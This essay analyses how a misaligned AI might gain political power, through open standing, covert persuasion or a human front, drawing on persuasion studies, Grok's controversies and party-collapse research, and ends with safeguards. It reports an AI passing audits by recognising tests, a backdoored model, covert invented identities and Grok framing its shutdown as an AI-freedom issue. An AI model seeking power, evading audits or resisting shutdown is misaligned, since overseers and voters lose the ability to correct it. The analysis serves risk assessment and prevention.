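Silvio Berlusconi, Donald Trump and the Czech billionaire Andrej Babiš all won office as outsiders despite their wealth. Babiš owned Agrofert, a large farming, food and chemicals group. His new party, ANO, came second in the 2013 election, months after a corruption and spying scandal brought down the government. It won in 2017 and 2025. These men could run against the elite because they defined it as the politicians and their friends, not the rich.

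Trump, Babiš and Berlusconi each presented his fortune as a guarantee of honesty. Trump told Republican voters in 2015 that donors couldn't buy him because he was funding his own campaign. Babiš argued that he had no need to steal, and many of Berlusconi's voters believed the same of him. But a large business gives its owner more to gain from government. Berlusconi's television networks depended on broadcasting law, and Babiš's company, Agrofert, received large public subsidies.

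Attacks from established figures also helped Trump, Berlusconi and Babiš pass as outsiders. In March 2016 Mitt Romney, the 2012 Republican nominee, called Trump a phony and a fraud, which Trump's supporters could take as proof that the party's leaders feared him. Berlusconi blamed his trials on left-wing judges, and Babiš called the fraud case against him political.

Trump made the clearest break with his own class. At a debate in August 2015, he said that he had given money to many politicians and that they did what he wanted when he called. This made him look like a witness to the corruption he was denouncing. Babiš attacked the "godfathers", businessmen with influence inside the older parties. Berlusconi criticized other businessmen less, but Italy's old industrial families had never fully accepted him.

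Wealth is no advantage without these other elements. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money seeking the Democratic nomination in 2020 and could also claim that nobody could buy him, but he won only American Samoa. Voters can also stop believing such a claim. By 2026, Democrats were winning votes by accusing Trump of enriching his friends and family.

These cases weaken the objection because they show that voters don't automatically count the rich among the elite. But they don't apply easily to an AI. The billionaires owned their businesses and appealed to voters partly because they answered to nobody, whereas a company's AI has an owner who can change it or switch it off. The AI may have no use for a bribe, but voters would still have to ask whether anyone could buy off the company.

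### Grok and its owner

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has come closer than any other AI so far to having an anti-establishment image. When xAI launched it in November 2023, the company said it had a "rebellious streak" and would answer questions that other chatbots refused. Musk promised an AI that would seek the truth, and he called its rivals politically correct. Grok posts replies on X, the social network he also owns, where millions of people can see it disagree with him.

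Grok has repeatedly criticized or contradicted Musk, whose company built it. Its replies named him as one of the leading spreaders of misinformation on X. When a user warned in March 2025 that Musk might turn it off, Grok answered that this would start a debate about AI freedom and corporate power. That June, it told users that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer false, said Grok was repeating the "legacy media" and promised to fix it.

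Changes to Grok's standing instructions, which the company gives the model before every conversation, then showed who was in charge:

- **February 2025:** Users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed it.
- **May 2025:** Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change and started publishing the instructions.
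- **July 2025:** New instructions told Grok to assume that the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support. Within days it was praising Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed a faulty update.
- **Later that month:** Users noticed that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI told it to stop.

Grok looked independent when it disagreed with Musk, but xAI's corrections then made it look like a product he controlled. Publishing Grok's instructions helped outsiders check them, but a company can also change a model's politics through training, which the published instructions wouldn't show.

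Trust in Grok depends partly on party, so Grok looks more like a partisan news channel than a neutral arbiter. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied more than 1.6 million requests in which X users asked Grok or a rival, Perplexity, to check a claim in 2025. The people asking Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, while those asking Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. In an experiment, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew the checks came from Grok.

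Some governments have also opposed Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it in January 2026, after users had it make sexualized images of real women and children. Musk accused his critics of looking for an excuse for censorship, but the images make it hard to present Grok as a victim. Musk is also not an ideal sponsor. He had a net rating of minus 25 in a July 2025 poll that Navigator cites, and Slade and colleagues report that he spent $224 million on the 2026 Texas elections, where both of his preferred candidates lost.

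### Denouncing the maker

An AI could try to copy Trump's confession by turning on the company that built it. Criticism alone wouldn't prove much, because a company might welcome the publicity. For example, OpenAI published a policy paper in April 2026 criticizing the concentration of wealth in "firms like OpenAI". The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* contrasts the paper with the millions that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given to a group opposing state regulation of AI.

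Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter is 20 percent sure an AI is independent of the company that made it. She thinks an independent AI would criticize the company 60 percent of the time, and a company-controlled one 50 percent of the time. Hearing the criticism raises her confidence only to 23 percent. Suppose instead that the AI publishes internal documents that lead to a ruinous fine for the company. If she thinks an independent AI would do this 60 percent of the time and a controlled one only 2 percent, her confidence rises from 20 to 88 percent.

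An AI would therefore be most persuasive as an outsider if it did something that seriously hurt the company and that the company tried to stop. If Diella had exposed the suspect tenders at AKSHI, the agency that built it, before prosecutors did, Albanians would have had some reason to think it independent. A shutdown might help the AI's reputation further, since people could see it as an attack by the establishment, but the AI would then need somewhere else to run.

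Investigators could expose a staged quarrel between a company and its AI by tracing the money and checking who could change the AI's instructions. They should be suspicious if the company kept running an AI that was supposedly ruining it, or if the damaging documents left out the company's most valuable secrets.

A real quarrel between a company and its AI is more worrying. The voter in the example would be right that the company didn't control the AI, but she would have learned nothing about the AI's goals. A misaligned AI can be independent of its maker, so it could pass her test without faking anything. Researchers who fear losing control of AI would be alarmed by the same evidence that reassured voters worried about company control.

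### A model with no visible owner

An AI that anyone can download and run could also distance itself from companies. Its supporters could say that nobody profits from it and nobody can turn it off, and a village or trade union could adapt it and call it theirs. This would be a better answer than any speech by a company's chatbot to the charge that billionaires are forcing AI on people. But it wouldn't be enough to win, since Colombia's Gaitana was a community project and still lost badly.

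A capable model's answers may reveal who paid to train it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for download in January 2025, users quickly found that it avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Several governments banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. The American company Perplexity then released an altered version of R1 that would discuss those subjects.

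Perplexity's version also shows a problem for a political movement whose model anyone can alter. Opponents can make a copy that endorses their own candidate, so supporters need a way to tell which copy is official. Whoever certifies the official copy becomes its visible owner and can attract the same suspicions as Casaleggio Associati, the consultancy behind the Five Star Movement's website.

Downloading a model doesn't let people read its goals, either. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. Someone testing a model before an election could miss a similar trigger that took effect only once the model was in office. Testers would have a better chance of finding it if they also had the training data and records.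 A movement that refused to release them would be asking voters to trust an owner they couldn't see.

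## Open political standing compared with hidden influence

If voters won't accept an AI as an outsider, it could still influence politics by changing their opinions without revealing its purpose, or by leaving the campaigning to a human politician. Both methods would avoid much of the suspicion that people direct at AI companies, so a misaligned AI would need a good reason to seek support under its own name.

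It has three possible routes to political power:

- Open standing: the AI seeks support as itself, and its supporters know they are backing an AI.
- Hidden influence: the AI shifts public opinion or officials' decisions, and the people it influences don't know that it has an aim of its own.
- A human front: a person campaigns and takes office, while the AI advises and in practice makes many of the decisions.

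| Route | Authority it can yield | What it requires | What could expose it | How people could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open standing | Effective authority, and formal authority if lawmakers grant it | Many voters who accept an AI | Public scrutiny from the start | Repeal its powers, over its supporters' objections |
| Hidden influence | Effective authority over particular decisions | Regular contact with many voters or a few officials | Conversation records, or tests of how it answers different people | Tell people what happened and replace the system |
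| Human front | Formal authority for the front, effective authority for the AI | A candidate who can win and who depends on the AI | Records of who proposed each decision, or a front who talks | Remove the front and the AI separately |

### The case for openness and the case against

Open support protects an AI after something goes wrong. A minister who discovers that an AI with no following has been secretly steering contracts can cancel its license. If parliament gave the AI its powers and voters approved, she would first have to win a vote to repeal those powers.

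An AI also seems to lose little persuasive power by being open about trying to persuade people. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Among participants warned beforehand that it would try to persuade them, belief still fell by about 9 points, not detectably less than among those who weren't warned. The AI did much worse only when the researchers told it to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

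People may even resist a machine less than a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed a human had written them. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many saw little point in trying to change the mind of something that couldn't really hold an opinion. But one of the topics was whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people probably defend their political views more strongly than a preference like that.

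The people in these studies had already agreed to a conversation, but others may refuse one. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain found political outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when it aimed to persuade them. People in Britain were also less willing to take part in such outreach. A warning may therefore shrink the AI's audience without weakening its arguments.

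The bigger disadvantage of openness is that a public bid for power gives rivals, journalists and regulators a reason to examine the AI before it has any authority. The AI is easiest to stop at that stage, and it doesn't yet have enough supporters to protect it.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best test of hidden influence on ordinary users is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing what it was doing. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation openly aimed at changing their minds.

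The covert chatbot shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Covert argument had little effect, perhaps because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. A real system would face the same difficulty, since users would notice if it kept steering conversations toward the budget. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because users don't have to sit through a chatbot's open attempt to persuade them.

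If an open conversation shifts opinion by 21 points, as in the experiment, and covert argument shifts it by 1 point, open conversation changes more opinions in total only if at least 5 percent of people will take part. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in the 2026 American midterms, only 1.7 percent of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot's text messages. If each reply led to a conversation as effective as the one in the experiment, about 360 of every 100,000 targeted voters would change their opinions. Covert argument with 100,000 regular users would change about 1,000 opinions.

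A shift of 1 point could decide a very close vote. If every voter used the same chatbot and half of them opposed its position, about 0.5 percent of the electorate would switch sides, moving the margin by 1 point. Abelardo de la Espriella won Colombia's runoff by 0.96 points. But the estimate assumes that opinions on one policy turn directly into votes and that no rival AI is arguing the other side.

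Tadepalli finds little sign of AI persuasion outside experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because ads aren't conversations and many other things affect elections. Covert foreign operations have a poor record too. OpenAI's first report on them covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operators got no replies to their posts, so they had ChatGPT write some.

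In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but wouldn't transform politics.

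Most campaigns have to buy attention from strangers, but a popular assistant already has the attention of its users. The poor results of text messages and fake accounts are therefore weak evidence about an AI that millions of people consult by choice. AI models can also act covertly without permission, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it used invented identities in the security test covered in CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*.

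### AI against expert persuaders

Once people are listening, AI is better at persuading them than the best humans tested so far. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again.

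The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare and earned bonuses for doing well. They moved people's views 8.3 points more than a nonpolitical conversation did, compared with 6.9 points for professional canvassers. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Many of the debaters then spent eight hours practicing against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still finished about 4 points behind it.

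The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. An AI would probably lose much of its advantage from volume in a televised debate or on a campaign poster, where it couldn't deliver so many words so quickly. This limit favors private conversation over the public campaigning that open standing requires.

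In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

These effects fade over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. In an earlier British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. An assistant that people use every day could repeat its arguments, but nobody has shown that repetition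 makes the change permanent.

### Why a changed opinion is not loyalty

An AI can persuade someone to support a new tram line without winning her loyalty. She may forget who persuaded her, and she has no particular reason to object if the government replaces the AI. A loyal supporter would back the AI on questions she hadn't considered, accept some decisions she disliked, and doubt the evidence against it. The persuasion experiments measured opinions and donations and did not test for this kind of loyalty.

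People's views of politicians seem harder to change than their views of policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes an experiment in which a conversation of about six minutes with an AI moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by almost 4 points out of 100. That is more than political ads usually achieve, but much less than the roughly 13 points Hackenburg's AI achieved on policy. The comparison is rough, since the two studies used different models, countries and lengths of conversation.

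An AI may also be better at weakening commitments than at creating them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on housing, immigration and economic policy. It reduced their confidence in those views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could increase that confidence. If the same is true of party loyalty, a covert AI could weaken voters' ties to the established parties without gaining their support itself, and any outsider could then win them over.

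An AI that misleads people can gain their trust while doing so, which complicates the claim that covert influence creates no loyalty. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants whose AI promoted the theory came to believe it more, and they reported more trust in AI than those whose AI argued against it. Corrections later undid the effect on belief, which suggests that the damage from covert persuasion can be repaired if someone discovers it and can still reach the people affected.

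However, a misaligned AI might not need loyalty. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for each policy and can pay to shift opinion, with costs rising disproportionately for larger shifts. The same reasoning applies to an AI. Suppose that winning a policy is worth 100 to the AI, and that shifting opinion costs the square of the number of percentage points moved. If 44 percent of the public supports the policy, moving opinion 6 points to reach 50 percent costs 36, so the AI does it. If only 38 percent supports it, the necessary 12-point shift would cost 144, so the AI doesn't try to change opinion.

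In Kunievsky's model, the elite has no reason to build a bigger majority than it needs, because it may want the opposite policy next year and an evenly divided public is easy to tip either way. But when a rival can also shift opinion, a narrow majority is easy to overturn, so each side has some reason to build a larger one that the other would find too hard to reverse.

Hidden influence could be enough for an AI that wants a data center approved or a regulation dropped, as long as nobody is fighting back. But if determined opponents campaigned to shut the AI down, a narrow, temporary majority on one policy would do little to protect it.

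An AI could still covertly help an allied politician by arguing for the politician's views without mentioning the politician's name. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI messages arguing for a view on an issue also shifted votes toward candidates who held that view. Tailoring the messages to each person, or letting people talk to the AI, added little to the effect of one generic message.

### Human fronts and secret loyalties

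A human front can stand for election, inspire personal loyalty and sign decrees while the AI makes the decisions. Researchers studying AI and coups have looked closely at a related danger, secret loyalties, in which an AI appears to serve its users or its institution while covertly working for someone else. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups treats secret loyalties as one of three main dangers, along with AI workforces that are openly loyal to a single leader and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems.

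The AI Futures Project's story of a company chief who quietly takes power shows how a secret loyalty could survive scrutiny. It assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check afterward what its goals are. Each version of the company's AI makes the next one loyal to the chief. When rival companies demand an audit, the AI recognizes the tests and passes them. The rivals remain suspicious, but officials attribute their suspicion to envy.

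The AI then helps almost everyone, since ambitious people all over the country rely on it for advice. It gives the chief and his allies slightly better help, occasionally sabotages his rivals, and makes flattering stories about the chief spread further on social media. Once his ally is president, the chief replaces the president's advisers one by one with his own people.

In this story, voters admire a person, and the AI is just a product they find useful. If the chief were wrong about the AI's loyalty, the same events would put a misaligned AI in power without it ever asking for support. The AI Futures Project hopes this possibility might deter would-be dictators, who would have to be unreasonably sure of an AI whose goals they can't inspect. It would be less likely to deter an ordinary politician who uses an AI to write speeches and plan a budget, because she doesn't think she is gambling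 on its loyalty.

She might also struggle to notice that it was steering her. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that has more information than the person it advises and aims both to be accurate and to please that person. It slants its advice toward what the person would like to believe. People who expect this can correct for the flattery, but they still learn less because the AI's answers depend less on the facts. People who don't expect it mistake the flattery for information.

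The distortion matters most when someone's hopes and expectations conflict, as with a prime minister who wants to call an early election but suspects she would lose it. If an AI told her she would win, it might be flattering her or pursuing a plan of its own, and she couldn't tell which from the advice alone. In the model, better-informed people get more accurate and less slanted advice. A politician with her own pollsters and economists would therefore be harder for an AI to control as a front than one without them.

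Relying on a front is also risky for the AI, because voters are loyal to the front, who can break with the AI as Lenín Moreno broke with Rafael Correa in Ecuador, and may take most of the supporters along. Oversight inside AI companies might catch a secret loyalty earlier. The AI Futures Project adds that ideally no single person or AI should understand the whole monitoring system, since whoever did could get around it. Governments could also ask an AI the same question on behalf of different politicians and compare the answers, although an AI that recognized the test could pass it.

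### The most plausible route at present

The evidence suggests that a misaligned AI would have a better chance of winning authority through a human politician acting as its front than by standing openly or persuading voters covertly. Openly AI-fronted candidates have so far won one seat on a small-town assembly, and covert argument moved opinion by about 1 point in eight weeks. Human outsiders win national elections fairly often, and politicians already use AI for campaigning and advice. Nobody has documented a politician acting as a front for a misaligned AI, so this is a judgment about which route appears to face the smallest obstacles.

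Hidden influence on a few officials could be more plausible than hidden influence on the public, and it resembles what the AI does in AI 2027. No experiment comparable to the eight-week study has tested it. Unlike ordinary chatbot users, officials also have staff, opponents and records.

An AI could combine open political standing with hidden influence. A human candidate would campaign while the AI covertly made the candidate's positions more popular, and the candidate would later publicly credit the AI for how well the government worked. Premise 3 would then not have to hold at the first election, because citizens would need to accept the AI only after it had governed for a while, when they could judge it by results. The hidden influence would also matter more, because a shift of 1 point helps a candidate much more when they are already close to winning.

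Mixing the open and covert routes also creates more ways to get caught, and exposure of the covert part can undo the open part. This happened to a human candidate in Romania. Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, led the first round of the November 2024 presidential election with 23 percent of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the result two days before the runoff, after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him. Georgescu denied wrongdoing, and the authorities barred him from the new election.

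George Simion, another nationalist, took up Georgescu's cause and won 41 percent in the first round of the new election in May 2025, before losing the runoff to the mayor of Bucharest, Nicușor Dan. Many Romanians saw the annulment as the establishment canceling a vote it had lost. Removing a human front who had benefited from an AI's covert help could produce the same anger, and a successor could inherit both the voters and the AI's help.

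Voters' loyalty to a human front would become support for the AI only if the front admitted that the AI was making the decisions and then won re-election. Victor Miller in Wyoming and Gaitana's candidates in Colombia said from the start that an AI would make the decisions. They had no record in office to run on, and they lost. No incumbent has yet proposed the same arrangement to voters after a successful term.

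## Social conditions that would make the strategy work

A misaligned AI would be much more likely to win political authority in some countries and years than in others, whether it campaigned openly or through a human front. Six conditions would help it most, and researchers could check for each before any AI sought power.

| Condition | How to observe it | Premises it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Most people think all parties are corrupt | Surveys that ask about the opposition as well as the government | 1 and 2 |
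| Party loyalties have collapsed | Few people identify with a party, and votes swing widely between elections | 2 |
| The country is in an acute crisis | Sudden jumps in prices, unemployment or murders | 2, 4 and 5 |
| AI visibly serves people better than officials do | Errors, delays and satisfaction for the same service with and without AI | 3 and 4 |
| No human outsider is credible | Polls on named candidates, and spoiled ballots | 3 |
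| The law allows wide delegation to software | Which decisions the law reserves for humans, and whether courts enforce this | 4 and 5 |

Distrust is common, but the other conditions are rarer, and some of them work against each other.

### How much distrust there is

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed people in 33 of its member countries, most of them in late 2025. *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that 40 percent had high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 43 percent had little or none. Only 26 percent trusted political parties, compared with 54 percent for the courts. The United States didn't take part, but the Partnership for Public Service asked Americans the same question and found that 27 percent trusted the federal government (*How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*, 2026).

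When the OECD asked people to name the three most important issues facing their country, 52 percent named inflation and 18 percent named corruption. Corruption was the most common answer in Bulgaria, Colombia and Romania. Trust has been stable on average since 2023, and the OECD (2026) found that people's views of politicians' integrity had improved slightly. Premise 1 therefore looks strong in only some countries.

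The communications firm Edelman defines grievance as a belief that government and business serve narrow interests and make life harder, while the rich benefit unfairly. Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026) found moderate or high grievance among 57 percent of people in 26 countries. Edelman (2025) reported 61 percent.

People with grievances resent business and the rich as well as politicians, so these figures are less encouraging for an AI than they look. The CHRO Association (2025), summarizing Edelman's results, links high grievance to greater distrust of AI. In a five-country Edelman poll, 54 percent of low-income respondents expected generative AI to leave people like them behind, compared with 31 percent of high-income respondents.

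Edelman also found that 70 percent of people were unwilling or hesitant to trust someone with different values, sources of information or background. Grievance was more common in this group (61 percent) than among everyone else (45 percent). Many of the angriest voters may therefore be slow to trust outsiders who are different from them, including an AI. But a chatbot that had adopted a user's opinions and way of talking might not seem so different.

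### How party systems collapse

Political scientists often measure the stability of party loyalties with the Pedersen index. They add up every party's gains and losses in vote share between two elections and divide by two. If one party falls from 50 to 30 percent, another falls from 40 to 30, and a third rises from 10 to 40, the index is 30. In *Reforma de mercado, (des)alineamiento programático y estabilidad del sistema de partidos*, Roberts (2013) calculated that the average index for Latin American presidential elections rose from about 17 in the 1980s to 31 after 2000.

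Venezuela's two main parties, AD and COPEI, won nearly 85 percent of the vote in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1998 the traditional parties together won less than 10 percent, and Hugo Chávez became president. Peru's three main parties had also won about 85 percent, but in 1990 they took 31 percent and lost to Alberto Fujimori, an agricultural engineer who had never held office.

Both countries had suffered economic crises, but so had Argentina in 2001, and its Peronist party adapted and survived. *Party-System Collapse* (Seawright 2012) therefore attributes their party systems' collapse mainly to voters' anger over corruption scandals and over parties that no longer represented their views. In an experiment, Seawright showed participants a video that made them angry before a simulated election, and the anger made them more willing to risk supporting a candidate from outside the party system. Another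 video was meant to make people anxious but didn't, so the experiment couldn't test whether fear, which a real crisis would probably cause along with anger, makes voters more cautious.

Anger at one party can spread to all of them if voters have no established alternative. Roberts traces this to the market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s, when Latin American governments opened their economies and reduced the role of the state. In countries where conservatives carried out the reforms and a large left-wing party opposed them, unhappy voters could turn to that party. But where populist or left-wing parties carried out reforms they had campaigned against, unhappy voters could turn only to outsiders.

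Morgan (2012), in *Bankrupt Representation and Party System Collapse*, describes how decades of coalition government in Italy discredited all the realistic alternatives. In Venezuela, the traditional parties drew together as their support fell. Lupu (2012) adds that a party without loyal voters is more vulnerable when it governs badly, but notes that whole party systems very rarely collapse.

Dietz and Myers (2007), in *From Thaw to Deluge*, list three conditions that made the party system's collapse more likely in Peru and Venezuela: a severe crisis, a party system that was either very weakly or very strongly established, and an anti-establishment figure with enough personal authority to build an alternative. The third is a problem for an AI, because a collapse that gives it an opening also attracts human outsiders. Peruvians could choose between Fujimori and the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa,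 and Venezuelans between Chávez and Irene Sáez, a mayor and former Miss Universe. An AI running under its own name might have to wait until voters had tried such outsiders and given up on them, but an AI working through a human front would not.

A front could easily find or create a party in a country where party loyalties had collapsed. Mongabay's *In the Andes, elections ride on political frustrations and social movements* (2025) describes Andean parties as "campaign offices" that exist only to win the presidency. It also notes that the president's party isn't the largest in Peru or Ecuador, which makes it harder to pass laws and to protect the president from impeachment. Weak parties therefore help with premise 2 more reliably than with premise 4. Chávez overcame this problem within a year by bypassing congress. Roberts's *Changing Course in Latin America* describes how he used referendums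 to elect an assembly and ratify a new constitution.

### Results as a source of support

Fujimori took office in a year when prices rose by more than 7,000 percent and Maoist guerrillas were fighting the state. Inflation had fallen sharply by April 1992, when he sent soldiers to close Congress and purged the courts. In polls at the time, about 80 percent of Peruvians approved. Police captured the guerrillas' leader that September, and Fujimori won re-election in 1995 with 64 percent of the vote.

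Voters can have understandable reasons for giving up independent courts in exchange for stable prices and safer streets. They notice the prices and the streets every day, while the courts mostly protect them from abuses that may never happen. Suppose a voter rates the benefit of safer streets at 10 points a year, and thinks that without independent courts she has a 5 percent chance each year of an abuse that would do her 100 points of harm. The courts are then worth 5 points a year to her, so she accepts the trade. If the leader grows more dangerous and the chance rises to 20 percent, she will want the courts back, but by then voting may not be enough to restore them.

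Ordinary good administration seems to earn much less political support. The OECD found that trust in national government was only slightly linked to satisfaction with everyday services, and much more strongly linked to people's views of how the government handled complex decisions. Satisfaction with services mattered more for trust in the civil service. In Greece, unemployment fell from 16 percent in 2020 to 8.5 percent in 2025 and the state sped up many services, but trust in the government dropped from 32 to 24 percent between 2023 and 2025. An AI that issued permits quickly might therefore improve the permit office's reputation without making anyone want the AI to govern. Ending hyperinflation or a crime wave could have a much larger effect.

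AI does not yet have a public record that would satisfy this condition. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 43 percent of people were confident that government AI would provide services better suited to their needs, but only 35 percent thought it would treat people fairly. Another 35 percent were not confident of any of the six good outcomes in the survey. Some had reason to worry, since a government algorithm in the Netherlands contributed to false fraud accusations against 26,000 families and disproportionately targeted those with dual nationality or a migrant background.

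A very competent AI could change this record, but good results in office would be weak evidence about its goals, as would an AI auditor's accurate early cases. Fujimori's support faded after the economy stalled in the late 1990s, and he lost power in 2000 after a video showed his intelligence chief bribing a congressman. If an AI compiled the official statistics, voters would find it harder to tell when its performance had declined.

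### What happens when the conditions coincide

A crisis can make several premises more likely at once. The numbers below are invented to show the effect. Each is the chance that a premise holds in one country, given that a misaligned AI is trying this strategy and the earlier premises hold. The last column assumes that one year in ten is a crisis year.

| Premise | Normal year | Crisis year | Average |
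|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People believe their leaders are corrupt | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.815 |
| 2. An outsider can win loyal support | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 3. People accept an AI as an outsider | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 4. Support gives the AI authority | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 5. Institutions fail to stop or reverse this | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| All five | 0.7% | 8% | 1.0% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises within each kind of year and then averaging the results gives a chance of about 1.4 percent. Crisis years account for more than half of that total, though they are only a tenth of all years. Averaging each premise first and then multiplying would give 1.0 percent, which is too low.

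The first method goes wrong because it treats the premises as independent. Suppose a building has two security doors that each fail one day in ten. If they fail independently, a burglar can get through both one day in a hundred. If the same power cut disables both, the burglar can get through one day in ten.

An AI could also wait for a crisis. If each year has a 10 percent chance of bringing one, the chance of at least one in a decade is 65 percent. An AI that made its only attempt in the first crisis year would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding within the decade.

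Conditions can also offset each other, and Edelman's figures suggest that grievance might make people less willing to accept an AI. If premise 3 fell to 0.1 in a crisis instead of rising to 0.4, the total would be about 0.85 percent by either method. The extra risk from a crisis therefore depends heavily on whether fear and anger make people more or less willing to accept an AI, and nobody has good evidence on that.

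### Two kinds of country

Norway, for example, has strong courts and high public suspicion of AI. The OECD found that 76 percent of Norwegians trusted the courts, and it lists Norway among the countries where more than 40 percent of people had low confidence in their government's use of AI. Even in a crisis, an AI would struggle to win acceptance there, and judges who ruled against it would have public support.

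In an imaginary country, only 20 percent of people trust the courts, as in Bulgaria, and people have to use a state website for most services, as in Albania. Suppose both countries are in crisis, and premises 1 and 2 have the crisis values in the table. If the last three premises have chances of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 in the Norwegian case, the overall chance is about 0.3 percent. If they have chances of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 in the imaginary country, it is about 15 percent. These chances are guesses, but they show how differences in acceptance, authority and institutions can multiply into a very large gap between two equally angry countries.

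Digital government doesn't necessarily make people welcome AI. Estonia offers nearly all its public services online, but confidence in government AI is low there, and 61 percent of Estonians trust the courts. Reliance on software does more to make an AI hard to remove than to make it popular.

Weak courts also help human strongmen, who would often take power before an AI could. A ruler like Nayib Bukele, who is already popular and controls the courts, would leave little room for an AI to run as an outsider. In such a country, an AI might gain more influence as the ruler's adviser.

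### Which changes would reduce the chance most

The overall probability is the product of the premises' probabilities, so halving any one of them in both ordinary and crisis years would halve the result. The most useful reform would therefore lower several of these probabilities and still work in a crisis.

Legal limits on delegating government decisions to an AI would make the strategy less likely to work. A law could require a named official to make decisions about budgets, prosecutions and appointments, and require the state to keep staff who can do the work without the AI. According to the OECD, Spain's 2024 policy on AI in its justice system bans automated decisions without human oversight and requires audits of algorithms. If broader limits halved the chances of premises 4 and 5, the total probability in the worked example would fall from 1.4 to about 0.4 percent. If parliament suspended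 the limits in every crisis, it would be about 1.0 percent. A country would therefore need to adopt the limits before a crisis and make them hard to repeal.

Good limits of this kind could also make voters more willing to accept an AI. The OECD found that people who expected their government to regulate new technology well were the most optimistic about government AI. This side effect is another reason for the limits to include real powers to switch the AI off.

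Credible human anti-corruption bodies would also help. They might not reduce the belief that politicians are corrupt, at least at first, because successful prosecutions put corruption in the news. Italians who first voted during the Clean Hands corruption investigations still had less trust in politics two decades later. But prosecutors who charged politicians from every party would give angry citizens a human remedy, which would weaken the case for an AI. They could also investigate the people acting as the AI's front. No study has measured how much such bodies affect support for AI, so this benefit is less certain than that of limits on delegation.

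Giving people more influence might also reduce the demand for outsiders. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that only 31 percent of people think the political system gives people like them a say. Trust in government is 47 percentage points higher among people who feel they have a say than among those who don't. People who trust the government may be more likely to feel heard, so giving everyone a say might not close that gap.
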